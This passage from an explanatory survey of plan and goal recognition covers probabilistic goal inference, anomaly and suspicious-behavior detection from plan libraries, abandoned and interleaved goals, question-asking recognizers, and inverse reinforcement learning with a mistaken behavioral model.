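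Ramírez and Geffner's formula tolerates some inefficiency, but it can make the observer more confident as the actor's behavior becomes stranger, as Masters and Sardina (2019) showed in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*. In their example, someone on a grid heads towards one of three goals and then starts walking in circles. With a scale of 1, the probability of the leading goal is 96.9% before the first loop and 98.4% after it, and further loops never lower it. With a scale of 0.1, the probability rises from 42% to 48% over ten visits to the same spot.

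This happens because the formula's curve flattens as the likelihood approaches 1. When the observed actions suit a goal well, its likelihood has little room to rise, which limits the ratio between it and the likelihoods of the other goals. Wasted steps lower all the likelihoods and remove this limit. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the courtyard. If the woman also walks around the fountain, at a cost of 4, the likelihood of the archive falls from 0.88 to 0.018 and that of the mail room from 0.05 to 0.0009. The observer's confidence in the archive rises slightly, from 94.9% to 95.2%, even though both explanations are now very poor.

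Masters and Sardina also examined a simpler formula by Vered and colleagues, which divides the minimum cost of reaching a goal by the minimum cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the observations. In the office building, this gives the archive 59% instead of 95%. But if someone keeps wasting steps, the formula increasingly favors whichever goal has the highest minimum cost.

They proposed a formula that moves the probabilities of the goals closer together as the actor's behavior becomes less efficient, without changing the order of the goals. If a person wanders enough, the probabilities become almost equal, which could also serve as a warning that the person is trying to deceive the observer. The journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that the problem with the older formulas exists even when an actor is only slightly inefficient, though it may not be noticeable until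 the behavior is highly irrational.

This doesn't help with the locked door. An observer who doesn't know the actor's goal can be certain that her behavior is inefficient only if it is inefficient for every goal on the list. A mistaken plan is therefore hardest to detect when it is also a good plan for another goal. The route through the courtyard is the best way to the archive, so the woman seems efficient and the observer has no reason to lower its confidence.

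The formula can also make the pursuit of an unlisted goal look irrational. Masters and Sardina describe a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. If he heats the oven, they consider his behavior irrational because none of the three dishes needs an oven, but he may be baking bread. Lower confidence is the right response either way, although an observer who concludes that the cook is confused may offer the wrong kind of help.

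People seem to depend less on efficiency than these programs do. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses experiments by Berkovitz in which people watched movements and judged where they were heading. They often recognized the goals of far from optimal movements quickly and took longer to recognize those of optimal ones, possibly because an exaggerated movement can reveal a goal sooner than an efficient one that would suit several goals. A preliminary algorithm that combined planning with stored plans matched these judgments significantly better than existing planner-based methods.

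### Using time and better observations

The time an actor takes can give evidence about her goal that her actions don't. *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) gives the example of someone whose path is optimal for one destination but who stops for a long time along the way. She would have had no reason to stop and think if she were going there, so she may be heading for a different destination that is harder to reach. The paper's recognizer estimates how long an actor would need to think at each point for each goal, and compares this with the time the actor took.

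Accounting for planning time improved recognition on both simulated and human data, especially when the observer had seen only a few actions. How much it helped depended on how closely the assumed model of the actor matched the real actor. In the office building, a pause in front of the door might mean the woman is wondering how to get around it. But the observer's estimates would come from a map on which the door is open, so the observer wouldn't expect someone going to the mail room to hesitate there.

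An observer can also move around to gather evidence, as in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025). This observer doesn't need to know where the actor started. It maintains probabilities for each combination of goal and location, and searches for the actions that will reduce its uncertainty most. In tests on a grid, this approach significantly outperformed passive recognition. The observer still has the correct model of how the actor's actions work, and its list of possible goals always includes the actor's goal.

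Choosing observations this way can mislead the observer when the person's goal isn't listed. In one of the paper's examples, the observer can place a single monitor to find out which of two goals someone is heading for. A spot on the way to both would be a poor choice, because the person would probably pass it in either case. A spot on the way to only one is better, since a person who doesn't pass it is probably going to the other. But someone heading for a third destination won't pass it either, and the observer will count her absence as evidence for the other listed goal.

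## Detecting behavior that matches no known plan

Someone watching passengers at an airport may only need to know whether anyone is behaving unusually, not where each person is going. For this task, the designer can fill the library with plans for normal behavior and have the program raise an alarm when a person's actions match none of them.

*Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2005) describes a recognizer suited to detecting behavior that matches no known plan. It only separates the plans that are consistent with the observations from those that aren't, which takes much less computation than estimating which plan is most likely.

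### Keeping hypotheses consistent over time

*Efficient Hybrid Algorithms for Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand, 2009) explains the method with an example from robot soccer. The library has several levels, like the one for the space station, and each step has conditions on what the observer can see. For instance, behavior counts as kicking at the goal only if the ball is visible and close to the player, and the goal is within shooting distance.

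Checking every condition of every step would be slow, so the program builds a decision tree beforehand. The tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether the player has the ball, and each answer determines the next test until only the matching steps are left.

A step can match what the player is doing now but make no sense given what he did before. The program therefore marks each matching step with the time of the observation, then tries to extend the mark to the larger plan that contains the step, and so on up to the top of the library. The mark survives only if, at every level, at least one of these conditions holds:

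- The player was already carrying out this step or plan at the previous observation.
- It directly follows one that he was carrying out at the previous observation.
- Nothing has to come before it, so he can begin it at any time.

Suppose the first observation shows a player moving into position. The program marks the four places in the library where this step appears. It then removes one mark because the step there comes after others he hasn't taken, and another because the step there is part of scoring, which has to follow an attack. This leaves two hypotheses, that he is getting into position to defend or to attack. The program repeats this process with each new observation and reports an anomaly if no mark reaches the top of the library.

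Avrahami-Zilberbrand also let the program handle missing observations, people who leave a plan and come back to it, and limits on how long a step can take. Suppose the library of normal behavior contains only hunting and cashing a check. Without time limits, the program accepts the bank guard as a man who got his gun to go hunting, gave up and went to get some cash, since a person can begin a new plan at any time. But if the designer has limited bank visits to an hour, no hypothesis fits a longer stay, and the program flags him. It reports only that he fits no plan in the library, whereas Kautz's observer deduced that he was a robber.

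### Anomalous and suspicious behavior

In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka distinguish two ways of using a plan library for security. Behavior is anomalous if it fits no plan in a library of normal behavior. It is suspicious if it fits a plan the designer has listed as harmful, such as carrying a suitcase into a crowd and leaving it there.

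| | Anomalous behavior | Suspicious behavior |
|---|---|---|
| What the library has to cover | Normal plans | Harmful plans |
| When the program raises an alarm | The actions fit no plan | The actions fit a harmful plan |
| What a missing plan causes | A false alarm | A missed threat |

Whether to model suspicious or ordinary behavior depends on which kind of plan is easier to list. Fights have recognizable signs, such as sudden arm movements and people stepping too close to each other. Attacks on airport terminals are rare and could begin in many ways, but there is plenty of footage of ordinary passengers. In *Identifying Terrorist Activity with AI Plan Recognition Technology*, Jarvis, Lunt and Myers (2004) modeled suspicious behavior to help intelligence analysts sort through alerts. Their program looked for hostile intent behind sets of up to 20 alerts, and they report that it could readily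 separate true alarms from false ones.

Both approaches assume a complete library, as Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka acknowledge. An anomaly detector doesn't require a model of how attackers behave, but its library must cover every way innocent people behave. Avrahami-Zilberbrand's thesis gives the example of two friends waiting in a security line. One leaves for the restroom, then rejoins her friend near the front. The library has no plan for joining the line in the middle, so the program flags her.

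Avrahami-Zilberbrand proposed clearing a person in this situation if she is doing the same thing as members of her earlier group. This helps the woman in line, but it fixes only one omission. The thesis also proposes treating someone as suspicious for behaving differently from a much larger group for long enough. In its example, 24 passengers go to the gate and one doesn't. This rule could flag a passenger who only wants a coffee.

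### Tests on people walking

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested the anomaly detector on recorded paths of people walking. They divided the floor into squares, and each path in the library was a sequence of squares that someone had walked through. People never walk in exactly the same place twice, so the squares overlapped by an adjustable amount. Too little overlap made the program flag people for small deviations from a known path, and too much made it accept paths it should have flagged.

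The first tests used video clips from a public collection called CAVIAR. The researchers chose one normal path and two anomalous ones, one that curved differently towards the end and one in which the person turned back. They made 100 copies of each, adding random errors to imitate a camera's tracking. For the path with the different curve, the program made no mistakes when the overlap was between 11 and 15 centimeters, but some of its correct alarms came before the person had left the normal path. An overlap of 16 centimeters gave the best timing, with 1% of alarms too early and 1% too late. The program detected every turn back within about 2.5 seconds.

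These tests nearly guaranteed a complete library, because every normal path was a noisy copy of the same walk. A second, more realistic set of data came from an Israeli consortium developing security technology and contained 164 normal paths from a commercial tracking system. The researchers repeatedly built a library from about nine-tenths of the paths and tested it on the rest. The program wrongly flagged 4 of the 164 (about 2.4%). It also detected a person who turned back and another who stood still for a long time, but one example of each is too few to estimate how many anomalies it would miss.

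### Keeping an unlikely hypothesis because it would be costly

Some behavior is both normal and worth an alarm. Passengers sometimes forget their bags, so a library of normal behavior should include leaving a bag behind. An anomaly detector that uses this library will not flag someone who leaves a bag on purpose. A recognizer that picks the most probable explanation may not flag that person either, because people usually pick their bags up again.

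Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007), in *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, proposed ranking hypotheses by what they would cost the observer:

expected cost = P(hypothesis | observations) × cost to the observer if it is true.

They call this utility-based plan recognition. In their example, the observer sees a passenger walk, stop and bend down, but can't see whether she has a bag. She may have had nothing and be picking something up, or she may have had a bag and be putting it down. Both starting points are equally likely, and the library gives the next step a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

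| Hypothesis | Probability before scaling | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking something up | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Putting a bag down | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 40% | 10 | 4 |

Picking something up is more probable, but the program ranks putting a bag down first because of its expected cost.

The idea came from RESC, an earlier program for simulated air combat. When an enemy plane's turn could mean either that it was fleeing or that it was about to fire a missile, RESC always chose the missile interpretation, however unlikely. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's method weights the cost by its probability. If an enemy entering the observer's airspace has a cost of 10, the expected cost is 8 for an aggressive pilot who would do this 80% of the time and 3 for a cowardly one who would do it 30% of the time. An alarm threshold of 5 would separate the two.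 The costs have to be finite, because an infinite cost would outweigh everything else even at a tiny probability.

The program can also add up costs over time. In a simulation, 100 dangerous drivers zigzagged between two lanes while 100 safe drivers stayed in theirs, and the observer got the lane wrong a tenth of the time. Each diagonal move had a cost of 10. With a threshold of 50, the program identified all the dangerous drivers and cleared 99% of the safe ones after 20 observations of each driver. No safe driver changed lanes, so the test doesn't measure how often the program would flag someone who changed lanes several times for a good reason.

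Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka combined the two methods. The symbolic recognizer runs first and reports an anomaly if it rules out every hypothesis. Otherwise, it passes the remaining hypotheses to the second program, which raises an alarm if the highest expected cost is above a threshold. This catches some harmful behavior that resembles normal behavior, but only if someone has listed the harmful plan in the library and given it a cost.

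### Hackers who hide their actions

A sequence of actions may also fail to match because the observer missed part of it. In their work on computer intrusion, Geib and Goldman had the program fill in hidden actions. It can infer a hidden action when a later action requires it or when the observer sees its effects, which are often harder to conceal. For example, a country might build a nuclear device in secret but would have trouble hiding a test.

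In their worked example, the observer sees a break-in and later a report of deleted log files. According to the library, a hacker has to scan the system before breaking in, and deleted logs result from cleaning up. At least two actions must therefore have gone unseen. Geib and Goldman allowed up to three, which leaves room for one more, and the program found nine possible sequences:

- one with no further hidden action
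- four with a second scan, which would mean that the hacker has two goals
- two in which she gained full privileges, which points to theft
- two in which she altered a web page, which points to vandalism

Theft and vandalism came out equally likely.

A program that infers hidden actions is less likely to find that a sequence matches no known plan. If a disk fault had erased the logs, the program would still infer that the hacker had deleted them. Geib and Goldman also assumed that every report was true, though they recognized that hostile actors might plant false ones. Their paper works through examples but gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often inferences about hidden actions would be right.

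### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. If 10,000 people pass through a terminal and 10 of them behave anomalously, a detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else raises about 500 false alarms. *Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* studies this kind of setting in simulation, with a few hostile agents hidden among many harmless ones.

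| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving anomalously | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Behaving normally | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the roughly 509 alarms are real, which is less than 2%. With the 2.4% false alarm rate from the consortium's data, the share of real alarms would still be under 4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than 9 of the 9,990 people who behave normally, or less than one in a thousand. A test on 164 paths is far too small to measure a rate that low.

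Combining several signs should help detect suspicious behavior. Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe's *Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions* (2012) considers passengers who turn away when they see a police officer. Many people do this once for no particular reason, so the program analyzes a series of encounters. A clear U-turn in front of one officer makes a half-turn in front of the next count for more. In simulations of an airport and of dangerous drivers, the method outperformed the alternatives in several settings.

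In the terminal, if alarms were independent evidence, a second alarm for the same person would raise the probability of a real anomaly from under 2% to about 24%, and a third to about 85%. But alarms caused by a gap in the library aren't independent. If the library has no plan for guarding a bank, the program will flag the guard every day, and three alarms will be no stronger evidence of an anomaly than one.

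### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the observer's model failed to account for what someone did, but not what the person wants. In the CAVIAR tests, the path with the different curve, which the program was supposed to flag, came from a clip of someone just walking. A passenger who turns back may have left her passport at the counter, misread a sign or seen a police officer. The tracking system may also have confused her with someone else.

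The program detects unknown behavior by eliminating every plan in the library, so nobody has to estimate a likelihood for unlisted plans. But the result has no degree of confidence attached. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that there is no generally accepted way to measure how badly observations fail to match a library. The list of matching plans can end up empty whether someone strays slightly from a known path or climbs over a barrier.

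An alarm is therefore most useful when someone can follow it up. If a staff member asks the guard what he is doing, the designer can add his plan to the library, and the false alarms about guards will stop.

### Recent detectors

Several recent detectors learn rules or statistics from normal behavior instead of using a hand-written plan library. *TraceAegis* (2025), which monitors AI agents built on language models, is the closest of these to a plan library. It uses a language model to turn examples of the agents' behavior into rules, each with a named behavior and its usual conditions. The model is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most examples and discard outliers. This keeps the rules short, but an agent that does its task in a rare but legitimate way could break a rule.

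*Cerberus* (2025) applies a similar method to video. One model describes what people are doing in normal footage, and another summarizes the descriptions as rules for the scene. According to the paper, matching against a fixed set of normal rules often fails in complex scenes, and behavior can follow the rules and still be anomalous. Cerberus therefore adds altered descriptions to the normal ones, since anomalies often resemble some other recognizable action. This moves the method back towards listing suspicious behavior.

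For computer intrusion, *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) offers one way to measure a mismatch. Its system, ANCHOR, learns to reconstruct normal interactions between parts of a computer system and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of trouble. Rare interactions, such as running a program, can have large errors even when nothing is wrong, so each type of interaction has its own threshold:

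threshold = average error + k × standard deviation,

where the designers set k using harmless data. Suppose reading a file has an average error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while running a program has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If k is 3, the thresholds are 0.16 and 0.8. An error of 0.6 is then alarming for reading a file but not for running a program. This should reduce false alarms about uncommon types of interaction, provided the harmless data includes enough of them.

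*Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) detects unusual behavior without using plans. Its method, SYRAN, searches for readable formulas whose values stay nearly constant on normal data. In an airport corridor, one such formula might be distance divided by time, because most people walk at about the same speed. When someone's behavior doesn't fit, the observer can see which formula it broke, which is more helpful than an empty list of hypotheses. But the broken formula doesn't explain the behavior, since a woman running down the corridor would break it whether she was late for her flight or had just stolen a bag.

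## People who pursue several goals, drop goals or change course

A recognizer can misread someone's actions even if its library is correct and contains every plan she follows. The library gives each plan's steps and their order, but the recognizer also needs a model of execution, which describes how people choose what to do next and whether they always finish what they start. If that model is wrong, an anomaly detector may not raise an alarm, because each of her actions still matches a known plan.

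The patent application *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (Geib, 2007) lists simplifications common in early work. Researchers assumed that the actor followed one plan at a time and never abandoned it. They also assumed that the observer saw every action and could conclude nothing from an action that didn't occur.

### Several plans at once

*A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* (Geib, Maraist and Goldman, 2008) gives the example of someone looking after a small child, doing laundry and cleaning the kitchen. If each of ten actions could belong to any of the three jobs, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign them, and twenty actions give about 3.5 billion. Few actions are that ambiguous, but wetting a cloth could be part of all three jobs.

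One way to avoid this search is to assume that each action continues what the person was last doing. Sandra Carberry devised a rule of this kind in 1985 for dialogue programs. The program first tries to fit a new remark into the subgoal under discussion, then into the goal above it, and so on up until one fits. This makes sense in a conversation, where people tend to stay on a subject. But in the kitchen, if a woman wipes the counter and then wets a cloth to clean the child's face, a program using this rule would wrongly conclude that the cloth is for the counter.

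PHATT, a later recognizer by Geib and Goldman, keeps every explanation, whereas Kautz's observer considers only those with the fewest plans. When a new action arrives, PHATT copies each explanation once for every way the action could continue a plan in that explanation, and once for every new plan the action could begin.

Mirsky and Gal (2017), in *SLIM*, illustrate the computational burden with the example of a baker. When he takes out the eggs, the next step is to find the whisk, whatever he is baking, but PHATT has to maintain a separate explanation for every possible recipe. Their own recognizer at first connects only neighboring steps, and works out which recipe they belong to only when that information is needed. It was significantly faster than PHATT, though the computation it needs still grows exponentially.

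### Choosing among the open actions

PHATT uses a model of execution that Goldman and colleagues proposed in 1999 and illustrated with their imaginary space station. An astronaut first chooses her goals and a method for each. An action is open if she has done everything that must come before it. She repeatedly picks an open action and carries it out, which may open others. The actions she didn't pick stay open.

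The observer uses the model to infer her goals and methods from her actions. For each combination of goals and methods, it works out which actions would have been open to her at each moment and how probable her choices would have been. For simplicity, Goldman and colleagues assumed that she was equally likely to choose any open action.

Interleaving causes no special difficulty here, because the next action can come from any of her plans. Suppose she opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature, and nobody on the station checks it without a reason. The observer infers that she is raising the temperature and also wants more power, more oxygen or both. There is about a 47% chance that she starts generator B next, and about a 47% chance that she raises the thermostat next.

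The observer can also learn from what she doesn't do. In the example below, she opens panel 1 and starts generator B. These two steps are enough to get more power, but to make oxygen she would also have to start the oxygen generator. She turns to the temperature instead.

| Actions so far | Wants more power | Wants more oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Opens panel 1 and starts generator B | 64% | 64% |
| Then checks the temperature | 74% | 48% |
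| Then raises the thermostat | 83% | 31% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because she may want both. If she were using this method to make oxygen, she could have taken the last step both times she did something else. Kautz's theory couldn't use this evidence because it had no way to represent an action that hasn't happened yet. It could only omit the action or represent it as never happening.

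The model also allows the observer to help the person it is watching. In a kitchen version of one of Goldman and colleagues' examples, a woman boils water, the first step in making both tea and pasta. Each goal then has a probability of 67%. If she puts a tea bag in a cup, the probability of pasta falls to 33%, and there is an 83% chance that she will pour the tea next. If a robot puts the tea bag in the cup for her, both goals stay at 67%, and the chance that she will pour the tea next is 50%. If the model didn't distinguish her actions from the robot's, the robot would treat its own action as evidence of what she wants.

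Because the model assumes that people choose all their goals at the start, it has trouble with someone who adopts one later. When a new goal first appears, the program by Geib and colleagues recounts the open actions at each earlier step, as if the person had had the goal all along. Suppose a woman has taken six steps of the laundry, with only one action open each time, when her child spills milk and she starts mopping the kitchen floor. The recount gives her two open actions at each of the six steps. This makes the correct explanation 2⁶ = 64 times less probable, while an explanation that treats mopping as part of the laundry would have no such penalty.

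### Recognizing that someone has given up

People also drop goals, as the hunter did when she saw rain coming. *Recognition plan/goal abandonment* (Geib and Goldman, 2003), an earlier patent application, describes how other systems worked around this. Some considered only the actor's current goal. Some tutoring systems treated anything unrelated to the lesson as a sign that the student's attention had wandered. Others assumed that people would eventually return to an interrupted goal or report having dropped it. Geib and Goldman doubted that users would always answer honestly if asked.

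A recognizer that ignores abandoned plans also recognizes other plans more slowly, because it accumulates plans that nobody intends to finish and spends time looking for ways to complete them.

The most direct solution would be to let the person drop any combination of goals after each action. The designer would then have to supply a probability for every combination, and five goals give 32, counting the one in which the person drops none. Geib and Goldman wanted a simpler test. They could have looked for sequences of actions that were very improbable under the model, which would have shown that something was wrong but not which goal the person had dropped.

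They therefore calculated, for each goal, how probable it is that none of the actions since the last one that served the goal would serve it:

P(no action serves the goal) = (1 − mₛ ÷ nₛ) × (1 − mₛ₊₁ ÷ nₛ₊₁) × … × (1 − mₜ ÷ nₜ),

where n is the number of open actions at each moment from s to t, and m is how many of them serve the goal. The formula assumes that the person still has the goal and is equally likely to choose any open action. If the result falls below a threshold, the recognizer marks the goal as abandoned and removes its remaining steps from the open actions.

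In Geib and Goldman's example, someone has taken two of the three steps in one plan and also has two one-step errands. Three actions are open, so the probability that she runs an errand next is 2/3. Two actions are then open, so the probability that she runs the other errand is 1/2. The probability that she runs both errands before finishing the plan is therefore 1/3, so seeing her do this gives little reason to think she has given up the plan.

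The recognizer repeats this test for every explanation it is considering. To find the probability that the person has dropped a goal, it adds up the probabilities of the explanations that mark the goal as abandoned, then divides by the total probability of all the explanations.

### Four actions in a row

If half of the open actions serve a goal at each step, the probability that four actions in a row don't serve it is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. This probability falls much more slowly with each action when the person has many other things to do.

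| Share of open actions that serve the goal | Probability that none of four actions serves it | Actions needed to reach 6.25% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6% | 4 |
| One quarter | 32% | 10 |
| One tenth | 66% | 27 |

Geib and Goldman drew theoretical curves with the same pattern. The busier someone is, the longer the observer takes to notice that she has dropped a goal.

The 6% is the probability of seeing such a run of actions from someone who still has the goal, not the probability that she still has it. To calculate the probability that she still has it, the observer also needs to know how often people drop the goal. Suppose 5% of people would have dropped it before the run began, and those people never take another step towards it. The probability that she has dropped it is then 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0625), or about 46%, so she probably still has the goal.

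Runs like this also occur by chance if the observer watches for long enough. Over twenty actions, someone who never drops the goal has a 48% chance of at least one run of four actions that don't serve it. With a threshold of 7%, the recognizer would therefore mark the goal as abandoned for nearly half of the people who still have it.

### A load in the washing machine

A woman starts the washing machine and then wipes the counter, loads the dishwasher, sweeps the floor and takes out the trash. In the library, the next laundry step is to move the clothes to the dryer. The recognizer counts this step as open as soon as she starts the machine, although the wash takes forty minutes. If one other action was open each time, the formula gives 6%, and the recognizer may classify the laundry as abandoned and remove the dryer step from the open actions before she gets to it.

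The library has the right steps in the right order, but the model of execution doesn't allow for waiting. Goldman and colleagues suggested that a more complex model could make an action more likely the longer it has been open. That would help with errands people are putting off, but it would make the mistake about the laundry worse. The mistake wouldn't occur if she sat down and did nothing until the machine finished, because the formula counts actions rather than minutes.

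She might instead have moved the clothes while the observer couldn't see the laundry room. The recognizer would still count the step as open and treat each later action as further evidence that she had given up, when she had actually finished. In their work on hackers, Geib and Goldman noted that designers could easily add a probability that the observer misses each kind of action. This makes a missing step weaker evidence that someone has dropped a goal, but the designer has to know which actions tend to go unseen.

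A person who uses an unlisted method can also seem to have given up a goal. Suppose the astronaut opens panel 1 and starts generator B, then gets her oxygen from a reserve tank that isn't in the library. If the observer ignores the tank because the library has no entry for it, she seems to turn straight to the temperature. The observer is then 83% sure that she wants more power and only 31% sure that she wants more oxygen, as in the table. Not seeing an action is good evidence against a goal only if the library lists every other way of reaching that goal.

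A later method for monitoring partners in a joint plan counts the steps that don't contribute to the shared goal. *Using SubOptimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* gives the example of a delivery truck that moves away from its destination. If the number of such steps passes a threshold, the observer decides that the partner has abandoned the goal, without waiting until the delivery is impossible. The threshold lets partners spend some steps on other plans. But a driver with many other deliveries will reach it sooner than one with few, even if both still intend to make this one.

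### Correcting a wrong guess in conversation

A program in a conversation usually has to reply based on one guess about the user's plan. Blaylock considered some wrong guesses inevitable, but found in 2001 that most dialogue systems had no particular strategy for recovering from them. Most also couldn't follow a user who jumped back and forth between plans.

BELIEVER, a program based on the 1970s experiments in which people committed to a single sketchy guess, was an early attempt to revise such guesses. When an observation contradicted its hypothesis, it was supposed to generate possible revisions, using different rules for different kinds of failure, and then choose one. Its designers never specified how it should choose.

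Blaylock designed his recognizer for a system that would help emergency dispatchers in Monroe County, New York. The recognizer uses an undo mechanism to change as little of its hypothesis as possible, without generating every alternative. Suppose a dispatcher is dealing with a car crash and a heart attack, and asks for an ambulance. The recognizer assigns the ambulance to the crash, but the dispatcher then says to take the patient to the cardiac ward. The recognizer can move the ambulance to the heart attack plan and keep everything else it has inferred about the crash.

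This approach suits conversation, where the user can object if a reply shows that the system has misunderstood. But a small change isn't always enough. If the dispatcher is running a training drill and the program's library has no plan for drills, the program could keep making small repairs to a hypothesis that was wrong from the start.

### Students who work by trial and error

In exploratory learning software, students often try something, abandon it and try something else. VirtualLabs, for example, lets chemistry students design their own experiments in a simulated laboratory. Teachers of large classes can't watch every student, so a recognizer could help them understand what each one is doing.

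One VirtualLabs problem gives students four substances and asks which react with each other. The most common strategy is to mix them two at a time. Another is to mix all four in one flask, which also gives the answer because the substances that don't react are still there afterwards. A student who has mixed two of the substances could be following either strategy, exploring, or making a mistake.

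In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) ran PHATT on 35 recordings of students using VirtualLabs. After seven actions, it had an average of 11,759 explanations per student, and in some cases more than 32,000. In a simulated domain from earlier research, the average never exceeded 32 over the first seven actions.

They proposed narrowing the list by asking the student questions. Asking her to describe everything she is doing would take too long and make errors more likely. Asking whether one complete explanation is right would be nearly useless, because a "no" would rule out only that explanation. Their program therefore asks about a single plan, which may appear in many explanations.

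If the student says that she isn't testing the substances in pairs, the program can discard every explanation that includes a plan to do so, whatever the order of the pairs. A "yes" requires more care because the plans are still incomplete. If she confirms that she is testing pairs and starting with A and B, for example, the program must keep an explanation in which she tests pairs and finishes with C and D. That explanation doesn't specify the first pair, so both descriptions could turn out to be true. The program discards only explanations in which no plan could develop into one that fits her answer.

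### How many questions this saves

The most effective strategy was to choose the question whose answer was expected to leave the least uncertainty. The program measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many explanations are about equally likely and zero when only one remains. For each possible question, it calculated

expected uncertainty = P(yes) × entropy after "yes" + P(no) × entropy after "no",

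and asked the question with the lowest result. Mirsky and colleagues compared this with choosing plans to ask about at random. For the VirtualLabs recordings, they counted how many questions each strategy took to narrow the list as far as possible.

| Actions observed | Explanations at the start | Random questions | Lowest-entropy questions | Questions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
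| 4 | 83 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 363 | 24.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 2,011 | 36.3 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 11,759 | 27.8 | 18.3 | 9.5 |

Asking about the most probable plan worked nearly as well, taking 18.9 questions after seven actions. The questions usually narrowed the VirtualLabs list to one explanation. In the simulated domain, about 30% of the explanations remained because no further question could separate them.

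Eighteen questions about seven actions is still far too many for a student who is trying to work. Many of them are unavoidable, since narrowing 11,759 explanations to one would take about 14 questions even if every answer halved the list. Mirsky and colleagues recognized that interruptions can disrupt learning and that only a few questions are practical. They emphasized that the lowest-entropy strategy was significantly better than the others over the first five questions.

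Experts had identified the correct explanation for each recording, so the tests don't show how well students could answer. A student who is just trying things out may not know whether she will test every pair. Asking whether she plans to mix all four substances in one flask could also change what she does, because it tells her about a quicker method. If she answers truthfully but later switches strategies, the program may already have discarded the explanation that now fits.

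Mirsky and colleagues proved that their method never discards an explanation that could develop into the correct one, provided that the student's plans don't change and the method starts with every explanation that could be correct. If her strategy isn't in the library, she may truthfully answer "no" to one question after another. The method stops asking when one explanation remains, so it can end up with a wrong one that she was never asked to confirm.

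## Inferring rewards from people who do not share the observer's model

The recognizers described so far choose among separate plans or goals, but people usually want several things to different degrees. Someone deciding where to have lunch may care about the food, the price and the length of the walk. Inverse reinforcement learning represents such preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and estimates that function from what the person does.

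In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward function that somebody has supplied. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem in 2000: inferring the reward function from observed behavior. This is useful when people can do a task well but can't write down what makes a performance good. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

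### What replaces the plan library

The observer needs two things in place of a library. One is a space of possible reward functions. The other is a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to her actions. A common choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′)),

where s is the situation, a is an action, and the sum runs over every action open to the person. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones. The positive number β sets how reliably she picks the better action. Near 0 she chooses almost at random, and as β grows she nearly always picks the best. Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood applies the same idea to the costs of plans.

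Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists assume that the person always picks what is best for her at that moment, but that the observer cannot see some of her reasons. If she craves soup one day, her choice looks random only to the observer, who doesn't know about the craving.

Inferring rewards does not require a list of plans. An observer who thinks a man values venison, and who has a description of what bows do, can make sense of his taking a bow to the woods. But the observer now assumes that the space of candidate reward functions contains the man's real one, and that the model of how he behaves is correct.

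### The woman who eats at the café

A woman works near a café and a noodle bar. She prefers noodles, but she thinks the noodle bar is open only when its neon sign is lit. The bar is open every day, but its faulty sign lights up only one day in ten, so she eats at the café nine days out of ten and at the noodle bar on the other day.

Suppose the observer knows that both places are always open and assumes that she knows it too. Lunch is a single choice, so Q is just the reward for eating at each place. If β is 1, the formula gives

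P(café) ÷ P(noodle bar) = exp(reward of café − reward of noodle bar) = 9,

and the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2 units in favor of the café. The observer has her preference backwards, and watching her for longer makes it surer of the mistake.

| Days observed | Estimated preference for the café | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.1 to 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

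The comparison with plan libraries does not hold here, because adding more rewards wouldn't fix the error. A designer could have fixed the bank guard error by adding the missing plan to the library, but "She prefers noodles" was in the observer's space of rewards from the start. The mistake is in the behavioral model, which leaves out what she believes about the sign. Pollack's separation of the actor's beliefs from the observer's is missing from this formula, as it was from the earlier set of rules.

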